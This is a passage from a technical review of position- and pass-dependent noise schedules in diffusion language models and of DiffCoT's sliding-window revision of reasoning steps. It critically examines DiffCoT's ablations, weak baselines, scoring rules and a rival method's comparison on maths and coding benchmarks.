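DiffCoT's ranking sets how noisy each version of a step is. Cao and colleagues combine versions of different steps into one chain using a rule that makes later steps noisier than earlier ones. This idea comes from previous work on text, video and robotics.

### Why a uniform schedule suits reasoning badly

LLaDA's schedule masks every position with the same probability. At t = 0.5, the 24 in "6 × 4 = 24" and the 19 in "24 − 5 = 19" are each visible half the time, so the network is trained to predict premises from conclusions as often as conclusions from premises. That helps on Countdown, where the question states the target. In a word problem, a conclusion that appears before its premises is a guess, and the model may then generate steps to fit it.

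Equal noise also doesn't match how uncertainty grows along a sequence. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) points out that a little uncertainty about an early token implies much more uncertainty about a later one. If the product in the pen problem could be 24 or 26, every number computed from it is in doubt too. When Chen and colleagues trained a left-to-right video model with the same noise level on every frame, its videos jumped abruptly from one frame to the next.

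However, a decoder can impose some order on its own. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models keep their accuracy when the prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, while autoregressive models get much worse. Confidence-based unmasking delays uncertain tokens, such as the final answer, until the reasoning has settled. The paper also describes cases where this effect weakens, and the effect is hard to square with Liao and Li's finding that LLaDA had committed 78% of its answers by pass 2 of an arithmetic test. The order seems to depend on the task and the format, which is a reason to build the order into the schedule.

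One way to do that is to set each masked token's noise level according to the visible tokens near it. Ye and colleagues did this in training Dream, reasoning that a masked token with plenty of visible text around it is easier to predict and should count as less noisy. A parameter controls how quickly a visible token's influence fades with distance. The method does not favor left over right.

### Noise that depends on position and pass

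The more common approach uses a noise level f(n, t) that depends on both the position n and the pass t. Ordinary diffusion is the special case in which the noise level is the same at every position. Autoregressive generation is the opposite extreme, with no noise on the tokens already written and maximum noise on the rest.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *AR-Diffusion*, worked between these extremes. They add Gaussian noise to token embeddings, as Plaid does, but the noise level rises in a straight line from left to right. For a text of N tokens and a maximum noise level T,

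f(n, t) = tₛ + (n − nₛ) × (T − tₛ) / (2N − nₛ), limited to the range 0 to T

The line starts at the point (nₛ, tₛ). During generation, the starting noise tₛ first falls from T to 0 while nₛ stays at 0. Then nₛ moves from 0 to N, and every token it passes is clean. With four tokens and a maximum noise level of 100, the noise levels are as follows.

| Start of the line | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
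|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, noise 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position 0, noise 50 | 56 | 63 | 69 | 75 |
| Position 0, noise 0 | 13 | 25 | 38 | 50 |
| Position 2, noise 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| Position 4, noise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model denoises all four tokens together but finishes the left ones first, so they can guide the others. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier text diffusion models on summarisation, translation and writing a sentence from a list of concepts, and up to 600 times the speed at similar quality. None of these tasks involves a chain of reasoning.

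*Diffusion Forcing* lets the user choose the noise schedule at generation time. In training, each token gets an independent random noise level, so the network learns to handle any combination. The user then writes the schedule as a grid, with a row for each pass and a column for each position. In one schedule, which Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues call zig-zag sampling, the sampler cleans token 1 fully and token 2 partly while token 3 stays pure noise, then finishes token 2 and starts on token 3. This keeps later tokens more uncertain than the next one.

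The researchers tested the method on video, maze planning, robot control and time series, but not on language. One of the robot results is relevant to exposure bias. A robot arm had to swap two pieces of fruit, and succeeded 80% of the time. When the researchers disturbed the camera images, they marked those images as noisy in the model's input, and the success rate fell only to 76%. A baseline that had to treat every image as correct succeeded 48% of the time. Similar labelling stabilised long videos. When the sampler labelled frames it had already generated as slightly noisy, the video stayed coherent for 1,000 frames, while the baselines broke down soon after the length they had trained on.

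So a noise label can keep a model from relying too heavily on its own earlier output. In both cases, though, someone had to supply the label. Wrong steps in a chain of thought aren't labeled, and finding them is much of the problem.

*Diffusion Forcing* does not fix a window, but *Rolling Diffusion Models* (2024) does. The model works only on the frames inside a sliding window, the stretch that may still change. If the window holds W frames, numbered w = 0 to W − 1, a simple schedule of this kind is

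noise level = (w + t) / W, with t falling from 1 to 0 in each round

For W = 3, one round lowers the noise levels of the three frames from 1/3, 2/3 and 1 to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The first frame is now clean and leaves the window, the others move up one place, and a frame of pure noise enters at the end. The levels in the window are then exactly 1/3, 2/3 and 1 again, as the method requires. No partly clean frames exist at the start, so *Streaming Generation of Co-Speech Gestures via Accelerated Rolling Diffusion* (2025) describes a separate initial phase that takes a fully noisy sequence to the required staircase of noise levels.

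### Three meanings of "causal"

Work on these schedules uses "causal" in three senses, and a later step can influence an earlier one in only one of them.

| What is causal | What it does | Can later text change earlier text? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Hides later tokens from the network when it predicts earlier ones | No, unless the model writes the earlier text again after the later text |
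| Left-to-right blocks | Finishes and freezes one block before starting the next | Only within a block |
| Noise schedule | Keeps later positions noisier at the same pass | Yes, until the earlier position is clean, if the network can see both |

*Block Diffusion* (2025) combines the attention mask with left-to-right blocks. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the finished blocks before it. Tokens in block b can read only blocks 1 to b. Unlike the block decoding used with LLaDA, *Block Diffusion* builds this restriction into the network, so later passes can reuse the data computed for finished blocks.

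*Diffusion LLMs Can Do Faster-Than-AR Inference via Discrete Diffusion Forcing* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also builds order into the noise schedule. Its method, D2F, masks each block more heavily than the one before it and trains the model to denoise the blocks together. The model learns to imitate an ordinary diffusion model that sees all the noisy blocks, but it sees only the block it is predicting and those before it. During generation, the decoder starts a new block once the previous one is partly filled, for example by a third, and fills the new block cautiously until the previous one is nearly complete.

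D2F was designed for speed, and on GSM8K it raised LLaDA's throughput from 7.2 to 52.5 tokens per second with accuracy almost unchanged (77.3%, compared with 77.4%). A version built from Dream ran up to 2.5 times as fast as Llama 3 8B. The decoder fills masks using the same kind of confidence threshold as Fast-dLLM, so the causal noise schedule determines when blocks start but gives the model no way to repair them.

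*Blurring the Block Boundaries* (Mann, Fhima and colleagues, November 2026) introduces B3, a method that uses an earlier block to revise a later one, the opposite of the direction that matters for DiffCoT. B3 is meant to save the passes that decoders waste near the ends of blocks. In one test with DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model, these stretches took 40% of the passes and produced 17% of the tokens. B3 starts block 2 before block 1 is finished. The model drafts block 2 from the unfinished block 1, including any mistakes, and edits block 2 once block 1 has settled. It never uses block 2 to predict block 1, so its predictions for block 1 are exactly what they would have been without B3. Across three models, average speed rose by 11.5% to 14.5%, and average accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points. In the pen problem, B3 could correct a second step drafted from an unfinished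 first step, but it could not use the second step to find an error in the first.

### Order alone is not enough

Making later text noisier also doesn't guarantee good results. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Block Diffusion Language Models* that when a model decodes several blocks at once, usually about two are active, with a large gap in noise between them. D2F trains on a long row of noisy blocks whose masking levels overlap heavily. Jin and colleagues instead train on short groups of blocks and draw each block's masking level at random between the previous block's level and a fixed maximum, which they call a chain-uniform schedule. They then changed only the schedule and measured average accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval+.

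| Training schedule | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, one block at a time) | 84.67 | 6.57 |
| Increasing noise, as in D2F | 79.34 | 8.76 |
| Random levels, sorted so that they increase | 81.28 | 9.73 |
| Random levels in any order | 83.14 | 9.70 |
| Chain-uniform | 84.59 | 9.87 |

The unordered schedule did better than two of the ordered ones. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the five-point gap between the D2F schedule and the chain-uniform one probably reflects a real difference. Performance seems to depend on whether training resembles decoding, which is the old issue of exposure bias, so order helps to the extent that decoding runs from left to right.

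*Efficient-DLM* (2025) applies the same reasoning inside a single block. Near the end of denoising, the masks that remain tend to be at the right-hand end, so training should put them there too. The method masks position i with a weight of

exp[β(1 − t)i]

where β sets the strength of the effect and t is the share of the block that it masks. In a block of 32 tokens with β = 0.1 and t = 0.25, the last position has about ten times the weight of the first. As t approaches 1, the weights become equal.

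### DiffCoT's window

Cao and colleagues applied to whole reasoning steps an idea from *Diffusion Forcing*, a noise schedule that depends on both position and pass. Their window spans m steps, and its stride is the number of steps it advances each time. Noise levels rise from left to right across the window, as in rolling diffusion. For m = 3, the oldest step is clean, the middle one is somewhat noisy, and the newest is the noisiest.

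The underlying model is autoregressive, so its attention mask hides later tokens. DiffCoT gets around this by rewriting the steps. On each pass, the model reads the question and the current steps, writes new versions of the steps in the window to replace the old ones, and continues with the next step. The new step 1 comes after the old step 2 in the sequence, so the model can use the old step 2 when it writes the new step 1.

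With size 3 and stride 1, a chain of five steps develops like this:

| Pass | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | | | | |
| 2 | Rewrite 1 | Draft | | | |
| 3 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 1 | Draft | | |
| 4 | Frozen | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 1 | Draft | |
| 5 | Frozen | Frozen | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 1 | Draft |
| 6 | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 1 |
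| 7 | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Rewrite 2 |

The model drafts each step, rewrites it twice and then leaves it unchanged. A window of size 2 allows one rewrite, and size 1 allows none. The last two passes are needed only so that steps 4 and 5 get as many rewrites as the others. Without them, the step that contains the answer would be revised least. With a window of size m, the model writes each step m times, so the amount of text it generates is proportional to m.

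The table also shows that a small window provides little hindsight. The model first rewrites step 1 on pass 2, before it has written step 2, so only the second rewrite, on pass 3, can draw on a later step. With a window of size 2 there is no second rewrite, so the model never uses later text. It gets another attempt at each step with its own draft in view, which could fix 6 × 4 = 26 if the first attempt was a slip, but the later step "24 − 5 = 19" can't help it make that correction.

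That conclusion depends on how the window is counted, which the paper does inconsistently. In Equation 7, which gives the noise levels, the window has m steps including the newest, and the table above follows this count. In Equation 5, which describes a single pass, the newest step is outside the window, so the pass covers m + 1 steps. Under Equation 5, a window of size 2 would mean three rewrites per step, two of them with later text in view. Cao and colleagues describe a window of one as essentially autoregressive generation, which fits Equation 7 but not Equation 5.

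The window sizes are also slightly unclear. A table lists 2 under "#window" for GSM8K, SVAMP and the three easier levels of MATH, and 3 for the two hardest levels. These are most likely sizes, because elsewhere the paper gives "window = 3" as a setting alongside a number of steps. But the table's caption defines the column as the number of reasoning windows, which would make each of the two windows four steps long on a five-step GSM8K chain with stride 1.

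The paper's worked example fits neither equation at window size 2, because the model rewrites two steps before adding a new one. In the problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The model's fourth step subtracted the first 80 GB and concluded that 120 GB remained, ignoring that the download had started over. On the next pass, the model rewrote step 3 to add up the 60 minutes already spent, rewrote step 4 to say that she downloads the whole file again in 100 minutes, and added a fifth step to sum the times.

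The model did correct a false step, but step 4 was the newest step at the time, so no later step could have revealed the mistake. The question already contained the information needed to correct it.

### The training loss

Cao and colleagues train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of texts in which one is better than the other. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the original model so that the model doesn't drift too far. If w is the preferred text, l the rejected one, c the context, π the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy, then

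Loss = − log φ( β × [ log( π(w | c) / π₀(w | c) ) − log( π(l | c) / π₀(l | c) ) ] )

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β, a different quantity from the one in *Efficient-DLM*, is 0.1 here. At the start π equals π₀, the bracket is zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to about 0.626.

In DiffCoT, the context c contains the question, the clean steps before the window and the noisy steps inside it. The preferred text has the best version of each step in the window, followed by the best version of the next step. The rejected text repeats the noisy steps unchanged and continues with the worst candidate for the next step. The model therefore learns to improve on flawed steps in its context, whereas ordinary DPO on reasoning steps would show it only clean ones. This part of DiffCoT targets exposure bias most directly.

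Cao and colleagues train DiffCoT to turn every noisy version into the best candidate, although the paper's notation suggests that the model learns to move from one noise level to the next lower one, as diffusion models usually do. The first and second rewrites in the table above therefore have the same target. In training, only the choice of contexts reflects the gradual decrease in noise. When the model generates, it doesn't receive a noise level as input and its own drafts aren't ranked, so the schedule then means only that newer steps have been rewritten fewer times.

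The loss also seems to do little to train DiffCoT to leave a good step unchanged, since the rejected text normally contains a lower-ranked version of each noisy step. SRD, in contrast, trains on correct chains paired with themselves. Most of the lower-ranked steps in the hard-hat example were true, so DiffCoT may learn to rewrite correct steps.

The idea of aiming straight for the best version comes from *DiffPO*, where Chen and colleagues call it a consistency loss. They add a second term to preserve the model's ability to write ordinary text. When a 9-billion-parameter DiffPO model rewrote the responses of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the responses' length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.1% to 49.7%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to rewrite whole responses in one go, although the benchmark measures general helpfulness and not whether a chain of reasoning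 is right.

The *DiffPO* derivation splits the ideal model into an original model that writes a response and a DiffPO model that rewrites it. With this split, raising the probability of rewriting the worse response as the better one also raises the modelled preference for the better one. The derivation falls short of the equivalence that Cao and colleagues claim.

### What the ablations show

Cao and colleagues removed parts of DiffCoT and measured the effect on two models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

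| Version | Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Llama3-8B, SVAMP | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DiffCoT | 64.4 | 76.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Window of one step | 62.9 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| Window of the whole chain | 55.4 | 68.5 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Shuffled noise | 62.6 | 75.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 |

Reducing the window to one step lowers scores by 1.1 to 2.0 points. This version can't rewrite anything, so the small drop is the best available estimate of what rewriting adds. Each test set had at most 300 problems, and the 1.5-point drop on GSM8K with Llama3-8B corresponds to four or five of them. Rewriting probably has some effect, since the scores are averages over three runs and fell in all four comparisons, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Changing β in the loss from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 lowered SVAMP scores by 1.4 to 3.0 points, as much as reducing the window to one step.

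DiffCoT also keeps most of its improvement over the original models without any rewriting. Averaged over the four columns, the full method gained about 3.5 points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and the version with a window of one, which does no rewriting, gained 2.0. The pattern was similar for ProSeCo on GSM8K, where training on faulty drafts helped more than correcting them during generation.

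A window covering the whole chain does much more damage, lowering accuracy by 7.7 to 9.0 points and leaving both models less accurate than they were before training. Cao and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between revision and order. With a window of one, each step builds on settled steps, but the model can't fix anything. A whole-chain window lets the model revise every step but leaves it no settled premises to build on, and repeated rewriting disturbs the structure of the argument.

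The explanation is plausible and matches the concern about uniform schedules. But the whole-chain version changes the stride as well as the window size, so the model no longer adds one step at a time. It also requires an autoregressive model to produce a complete solution given a complete set of poor steps, which may be difficult for reasons unrelated to order. Since SVAMP chains have at most three steps and GSM8K chains at most five, the experiment tests only one setting between the two extremes.

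When Cao and colleagues shuffled the noise by putting the candidates in random order instead of sorting them by success rate, scores fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They take this as evidence that the causal schedule is critical. But shuffling breaks the link between noise level and quality, so the drop may reflect the loss of the ranking more than the loss of the rule that later steps are noisier. A cleaner test would keep the ranking and give every step in the window the same noise level.

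### Free order and narrower reasoning

Masked diffusion models provide independent evidence that order matters. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) decoded LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA 1.5 both in the usual confidence-based order within blocks of 32 tokens and by always filling the leftmost blank. They sampled many answers to each problem and measured pass@k for different values of k.

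With one answer per problem, free order was competitive with left-to-right order and often better. As the number of answers, k, grew, left-to-right order did better on both maths and programming. With 1,024 answers per problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of HumanEval problems only in left-to-right order, and 0.6% only in free order. Pass@k fell steadily as the blocks got longer and the decoder had more freedom.

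Ni and colleagues trace this to words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Thus", which often mark points where a solution could go several ways. The network's predictions for these words are uncertain, so a confidence-based decoder fills them in later, with connectives that fit the text already in place after them. In left-to-right order, the direction has to be set at that point, and it differs between samples. Measured uncertainty at these words was much lower in free order, although the average over all tokens was about the same.

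They then trained LLaDA by reinforcement learning in strict left-to-right order, a method they call JustGRPO. It reached 89.1% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH-500. They also re-ran methods that allow any order in training under the same settings, and the best of these reached 86.9% and 41.8%. The model trained with JustGRPO could still decode several tokens per pass. On MBPP, its lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points at one token per pass to 25.5 at about five.

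None of this tests revision, because neither decoder changes committed tokens. The same mechanism may still apply to it. When the model rewrites a step with later steps in view, it is in much the same position as when it fills in a "Therefore" last, and the easiest rewrite is one that agrees with what follows. A short window limits this effect by keeping little later text in view, but it also limits how much that text can inform the rewrite.

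Free order isn't a disadvantage on every task. Ni and colleagues restrict their claim to general reasoning such as maths and programming. They point to earlier work in which free order helped on Sudoku and zebra puzzles (matching people to attributes from a list of clues). In such puzzles the easiest cell to fill can be anywhere, and filling it first doesn't commit the solver to a guess.

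## Accuracy and robustness of step-level revision

Cao and colleagues tested DiffCoT on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. They trained LoRA adapters on samples from GSM8K, SVAMP and the five difficulty levels of MATH, then tested on 300 other problems from each. The models had a limit of three to five reasoning steps, depending on the dataset. The untrained models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, although one version of the appendix gives a sampling temperature of 0.4. Training and inference on 500 GSM8K problems took about 11 GPU-hours. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training, averaged over three runs.

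| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 / 64.4 | 84.7 / 88.5 | 87.3 / 91.5 | 61.5 / 67.4 |
| SVAMP | 72.2 / 76.9 | 86.8 / 90.2 | 86.4 / 89.3 | 82.6 / 83.9 |
| MATH level 1 | 43.3 / 39.3 | 59.3 / 75.0 | 69.7 / 77.0 | 50.8 / 63.0 |
| MATH level 2 | 29.0 / 26.6 | 35.0 / 48.7 | 51.1 / 58.1 | 30.2 / 39.6 |
| MATH level 3 | 13.0 / 17.2 | 21.6 / 33.1 | 31.3 / 42.8 | 22.9 / 31.9 |
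| MATH level 4 | 7.4 / 9.5 | 10.5 / 24.4 | 14.0 / 26.6 | 6.1 / 11.5 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.1 / 3.8 | 3.9 / 13.2 | 4.9 / 14.9 | 2.4 / 7.0 |

Accuracy rose in 26 of the 28 cases and fell only for Llama3-8B on the two easiest MATH levels. The Qwen models improved most on hard problems, and Qwen3-4B more than tripled its score on level 5. Cao and colleagues suggest that learning from several candidate paths helps more on hard problems because correct solutions are rarer.

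DiffCoT beat all five rival methods in 25 of the 28 cases. None of the five rewrites finished steps. The strongest rivals were usually Step-DPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong versions of a single step, and Full-Step-DPO, which extends this to every step in a chain.

### Gains and sampling error

With n test problems and accuracy p, the standard error of a score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 88% accuracy on 300 problems, the standard error is about 1.9 points. Two methods tested on the same problems share some of that error. If exactly one of them is correct on one problem in ten, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A gain must therefore reach about 3.6 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise in a single comparison.

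On GSM8K and SVAMP, DiffCoT's gains over the untrained models range from 1.3 to 5.9 points and average 3.5, so several are within the margin of error. It beat the best rival method in all eight comparisons, but by an average of only 1.2 points, or about four problems. This is some evidence of a small advantage, although the comparisons aren't independent because the four models share the same test problems. Shrinking the window to one step lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 points, and these drops are also too small to distinguish from noise individually.

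Cao and colleagues report statistically significant differences over three runs. But repeating a run on the same 300 problems doesn't show how much the result would change on other problems.

The gains on hard problems are much larger than the sampling error. Cao and colleagues also repeated part of the comparison on the full test sets, and the Qwen models' gains on MATH level 4 remained. Qwen3-4B rose from 8.2% to 22.6%, and Qwen3-8B from 12.6% to 23.2%. Llama3-8B rose only from 6.0% to 7.8%, below the 8.6% it reached with Step-DPO.

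### Baselines far below ordinary use

In these experiments, the untrained models score much lower than their developers report. Meta reports 79.6% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MATH for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports 87.6% on MATH for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 87.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B without its long "thinking" mode and 97.4% with it.

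The table compares these figures, in percent, with those in the DiffCoT paper. The approximate MATH scores are averages over the five levels, weighted by each level's size in the full test set. The last row uses AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and its developer score comes from Qwen.

| Model and test | Developer's score, untrained | DiffCoT paper, untrained | DiffCoT paper, after training |
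|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 79.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 30.0 | about 14 | about 15 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MATH | 87.6 | about 17 | about 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 87.4 | about 27 | about 37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2025 | 47.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |

In every row, the model trained with DiffCoT scores lower than the untrained model does in ordinary use. DiffCoT may be recovering part of the accuracy lost in the experimental setting.

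For Llama, part of the gap may come from using a different model, since the appendix links to the base version of Llama 3 8B while the main text describes the models as instruction-tuned. Prompts also matter. In the Hugging Face discussion *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, users traced a gap of about 7.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B largely to the prompt format.

The step limit probably explains much of the rest. The Qwen developers allowed at least 32,768 tokens of output, and a competition problem may not fit into five short steps. Neither Llama3-8B nor Ministral3-8B solved any AIME problems from 1983 to 2025 in this setting, so Cao and colleagues could not train them. This is surprising for Ministral, which scores 87.6% on MATH in ordinary use.

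With training on earlier years' problems, six steps and a window of three, Qwen3-4B solved about seven more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B rose from 8.8% to 20.0%, or about three more problems. These gains are real, but they came under tight limits on reasoning and don't show that DiffCoT would help a model that can write as much as it needs.

### Three ways of scoring an answer

The main results count an answer only if it is correct and in the required format. On MATH level 4, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 10.5% under this rule, although its text contains the right answer in 59.6% of cases. After DiffCoT training, the two figures are 24.4% and 78.3%. Most of the outputs that fail under this rule therefore still contain the right answer.

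Cao and colleagues address this by scoring the answers under two other rules. One takes the last number in the text as the answer, whatever the format, and the other accepts the right answer anywhere in the text. DiffCoT improves under all three rules, so they conclude that the gains reflect better reasoning. The table shows DiffCoT's gain over the untrained model in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, strict | Qwen3-4B, last number | Qwen3-4B, anywhere | Qwen3-8B, strict | Qwen3-8B, last number | Qwen3-8B, anywhere |
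|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| SVAMP | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| MATH level 1 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 4.3 | −1.9 |
| MATH level 2 | 13.7 | 38.1 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 16.3 | −2.9 |
| MATH level 3 | 11.5 | 47.6 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 34.5 | 1.2 |
| MATH level 4 | 13.9 | 51.3 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 27.5 | 7.7 |
| MATH level 5 | 9.3 | 30.5 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 42.1 | 14.5 |

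DiffCoT's claimed gain holds for Qwen3-4B and for the hardest problems. When a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, the gain for Qwen3-8B disappears on the first two MATH levels and nearly disappears on the third. Under that rule, Step-DPO also beats DiffCoT on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B (93.4% to 92.9%) and on SVAMP with Qwen3-4B (94.7% to 92.2%).

On MATH level 4, the last number in the untrained Qwen3-4B's text is the right answer only 11.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after training. DiffCoT seems to have taught the model to finish within the step limit and end with its answer, which is useful but different from correcting a mistake.

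Both alternative rules are imperfect measures of reasoning. The last-number rule fails on answers such as fractions and algebraic expressions, which are common in MATH. The most lenient rule can credit a solution that mentions the right number by chance or reaches it and then discards it. A checker that compares the final answers mathematically would better separate formatting errors from reasoning errors.

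### Continuing from bad steps

Cao and colleagues tested recovery from mistakes directly by corrupting chains of thought and having models finish them. For 300 GSM8K problems, they took a chain that was about half complete and replaced each earlier step, with probability ω, with a plausible step that had a low success rate. DiffCoT reached the correct final answer more often at every value of ω and on every model they tested.

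This measure, the correction success rate, covers cases where the model rewrote the bad step, ignored it, or had no real error to correct. In the hard-hat example, most low-ranked steps were true, so a low success rate doesn't imply a false step. If two steps precede the halfway point and ω is 0.5, a quarter of the chains contain no replaced step.

Models also often answer correctly when the beginning of their reasoning is damaged and never repaired. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy stayed robust when tokens or whole steps were randomly deleted from reasoning chains before models gave an answer, even with half of the chain missing. A model can often work from the question and whatever useful text remains.

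This test compared DiffCoT only with Full-Step-DPO, and Cao and colleagues used their own version of that method, which scores steps by success rates from rollouts instead of with a trained network. The test also resembles DiffCoT's training data more closely than Full-Step-DPO's, because DiffCoT trains on contexts that contain low-ranked steps. The result is reasonable evidence that this training makes a model more robust to poor context, and it fits the finding that most of DiffCoT's gain remains without rewriting.

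A better test would plant a step that is known to be false and record what happens to that step as well as to the answer. In the pen problem, the experimenter would replace 24 with 26 and check whether the model changes it back. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model corrects the planted step | Successful repair | Repair, followed by another error |
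| Model leaves the planted step false | Error tolerated | Error not overcome |

The same test on undamaged chains would give the break rate, and a run with a window of one would show how many right answers the model reaches without rewriting. Repairs are easier to count if the model marks them. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), each step is a normal solution step, a signal that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected version of the previous step.

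Checking whether a step is true would still miss rewrites that make a true step more useful. An experimenter could detect these by measuring recoverability, which *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that a frozen model reaches the right answer from a given beginning of a reasoning chain. Running the same frozen model from the old steps and from the new ones would show whether a rewrite helped.

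Detecting small improvements this way takes many rollouts. Using 16 rollouts before a single step and 16 after it, Xiong and colleagues could detect a change in recoverability in only 2.3% to 24.0% of cases across three models and five maths benchmarks. They estimate that detecting a typical change of about 0.05 would take roughly 1,600 rollouts on each side. Detecting a planted error that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50% would take only about 20.

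These numbers strengthen the doubts about DiffCoT's rankings, which use half as many rollouts. Xiong and colleagues sampled 27 candidate steps from the same beginning and found a median recoverability of 0.938, with only two candidates at 0.5 or below. If most candidates are about equally good, a method that ranks all of them and rewrites every step in its window is responding mostly to noise.

Self-Step Rejection trains a small adapter to reject the few bad steps as they appear and sample replacements. It raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points while generating 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. A control that rejected steps at random under the same limits changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +3.6 points. A similar control for DiffCoT, rewriting randomly chosen steps, would show whether its gains come from choosing the right steps to change or just from having more attempts.

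### A comparison by another author

In August 2026, Yang compared SRD with DiffCoT and other methods on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, using the same prompts and answer extraction for all of them. RISE and SCoRe train a model to improve its answer in a further attempt, while STaR trains it on its own correct solutions. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over five runs on up to 1,024 test problems per benchmark. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

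| Test | Untrained model | STaR | RISE | SCoRe | DiffCoT | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 31.0 | 39.8 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 43.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 52.1 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| MBPP | 51.3 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 55.4 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| MMLU | 63.0 | 66.3 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| PIQA | 81.9 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 91.0 |
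| Average | 59.4 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 67.5 |

Before further training, the model in Yang's setting scores close to Meta's figures on GSM8K and MATH, so this setting is much nearer to ordinary use than the DiffCoT paper's. DiffCoT gains 4.9 points on GSM8K here, compared with 1.9 in the DiffCoT paper. Yang had no reason to favour a rival method, so this is the best evidence that DiffCoT's training helps an ordinary Llama model.

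These results are weaker evidence for DiffCoT's sliding window. STaR never revises a step, yet it did slightly better than DiffCoT on MATH and was 1.5 points behind on GSM8K. RISE and DiffCoT are effectively tied on GSM8K, where a gap of 0.2 points is about two problems.

SRD scored higher than DiffCoT on all six benchmarks. Yang reports that every difference is statistically significant, though the two-point lead on HumanEval+ is only about three of 164 problems. The leads on GSM8K (2.7 points) and MATH (4.0 points) exceed their standard errors, which are at most about 1.5 points. But SRD is Yang's own method, and authors usually know best how to tune the methods they develop.

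Yang also trained each method on some datasets and tested it on others, such as training on HotpotQA questions and testing on two reading benchmarks. Over seven such tests, Llama's average rose from 67.7% to 74.9% with DiffCoT and 76.4% with SRD. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, rose from 72.9% to 77.3% with DiffCoT and 80.2% with SRD. DiffCoT narrowly beat SRD on two of the seven tests with Llama and on none with Qwen3. The gains carry over to new datasets, though most of these were question-answering tasks similar to the training ones.

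### How much comes from editing the chain

SRD's gains are easier to attribute to revision than DiffCoT's, because the untrained model writes the first draft. Any change in accuracy comes from the edits that follow. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 84.8%, so the earlier formula gives

0.228 × r − 0.772 × b = 0.076

SRD repaired at least 33% of the wrong answers, the rate if it broke no correct ones. If it broke 2% of the correct answers, it repaired about 40% of the wrong ones. On MATH, the minimum repair rate is about 18%.

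However, an edit can fix the answer without fixing the reasoning. One of SRD's operators replaces the conclusion, so the model could solve the problem again internally and change only the last line. Yang's ablations suggest that such corrections could account for much of the gain. The table shows accuracy in percent, including on CSQA (commonsense questions) and BBH (a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks).

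| Version | GSM8K | MATH | CSQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.2 | 31.0 | 74.5 | 79.3 |
| Full SRD | 84.8 | 43.1 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| Training on answers only | 81.4 | 41.5 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Training on full chains of thought | 77.5 | 40.8 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
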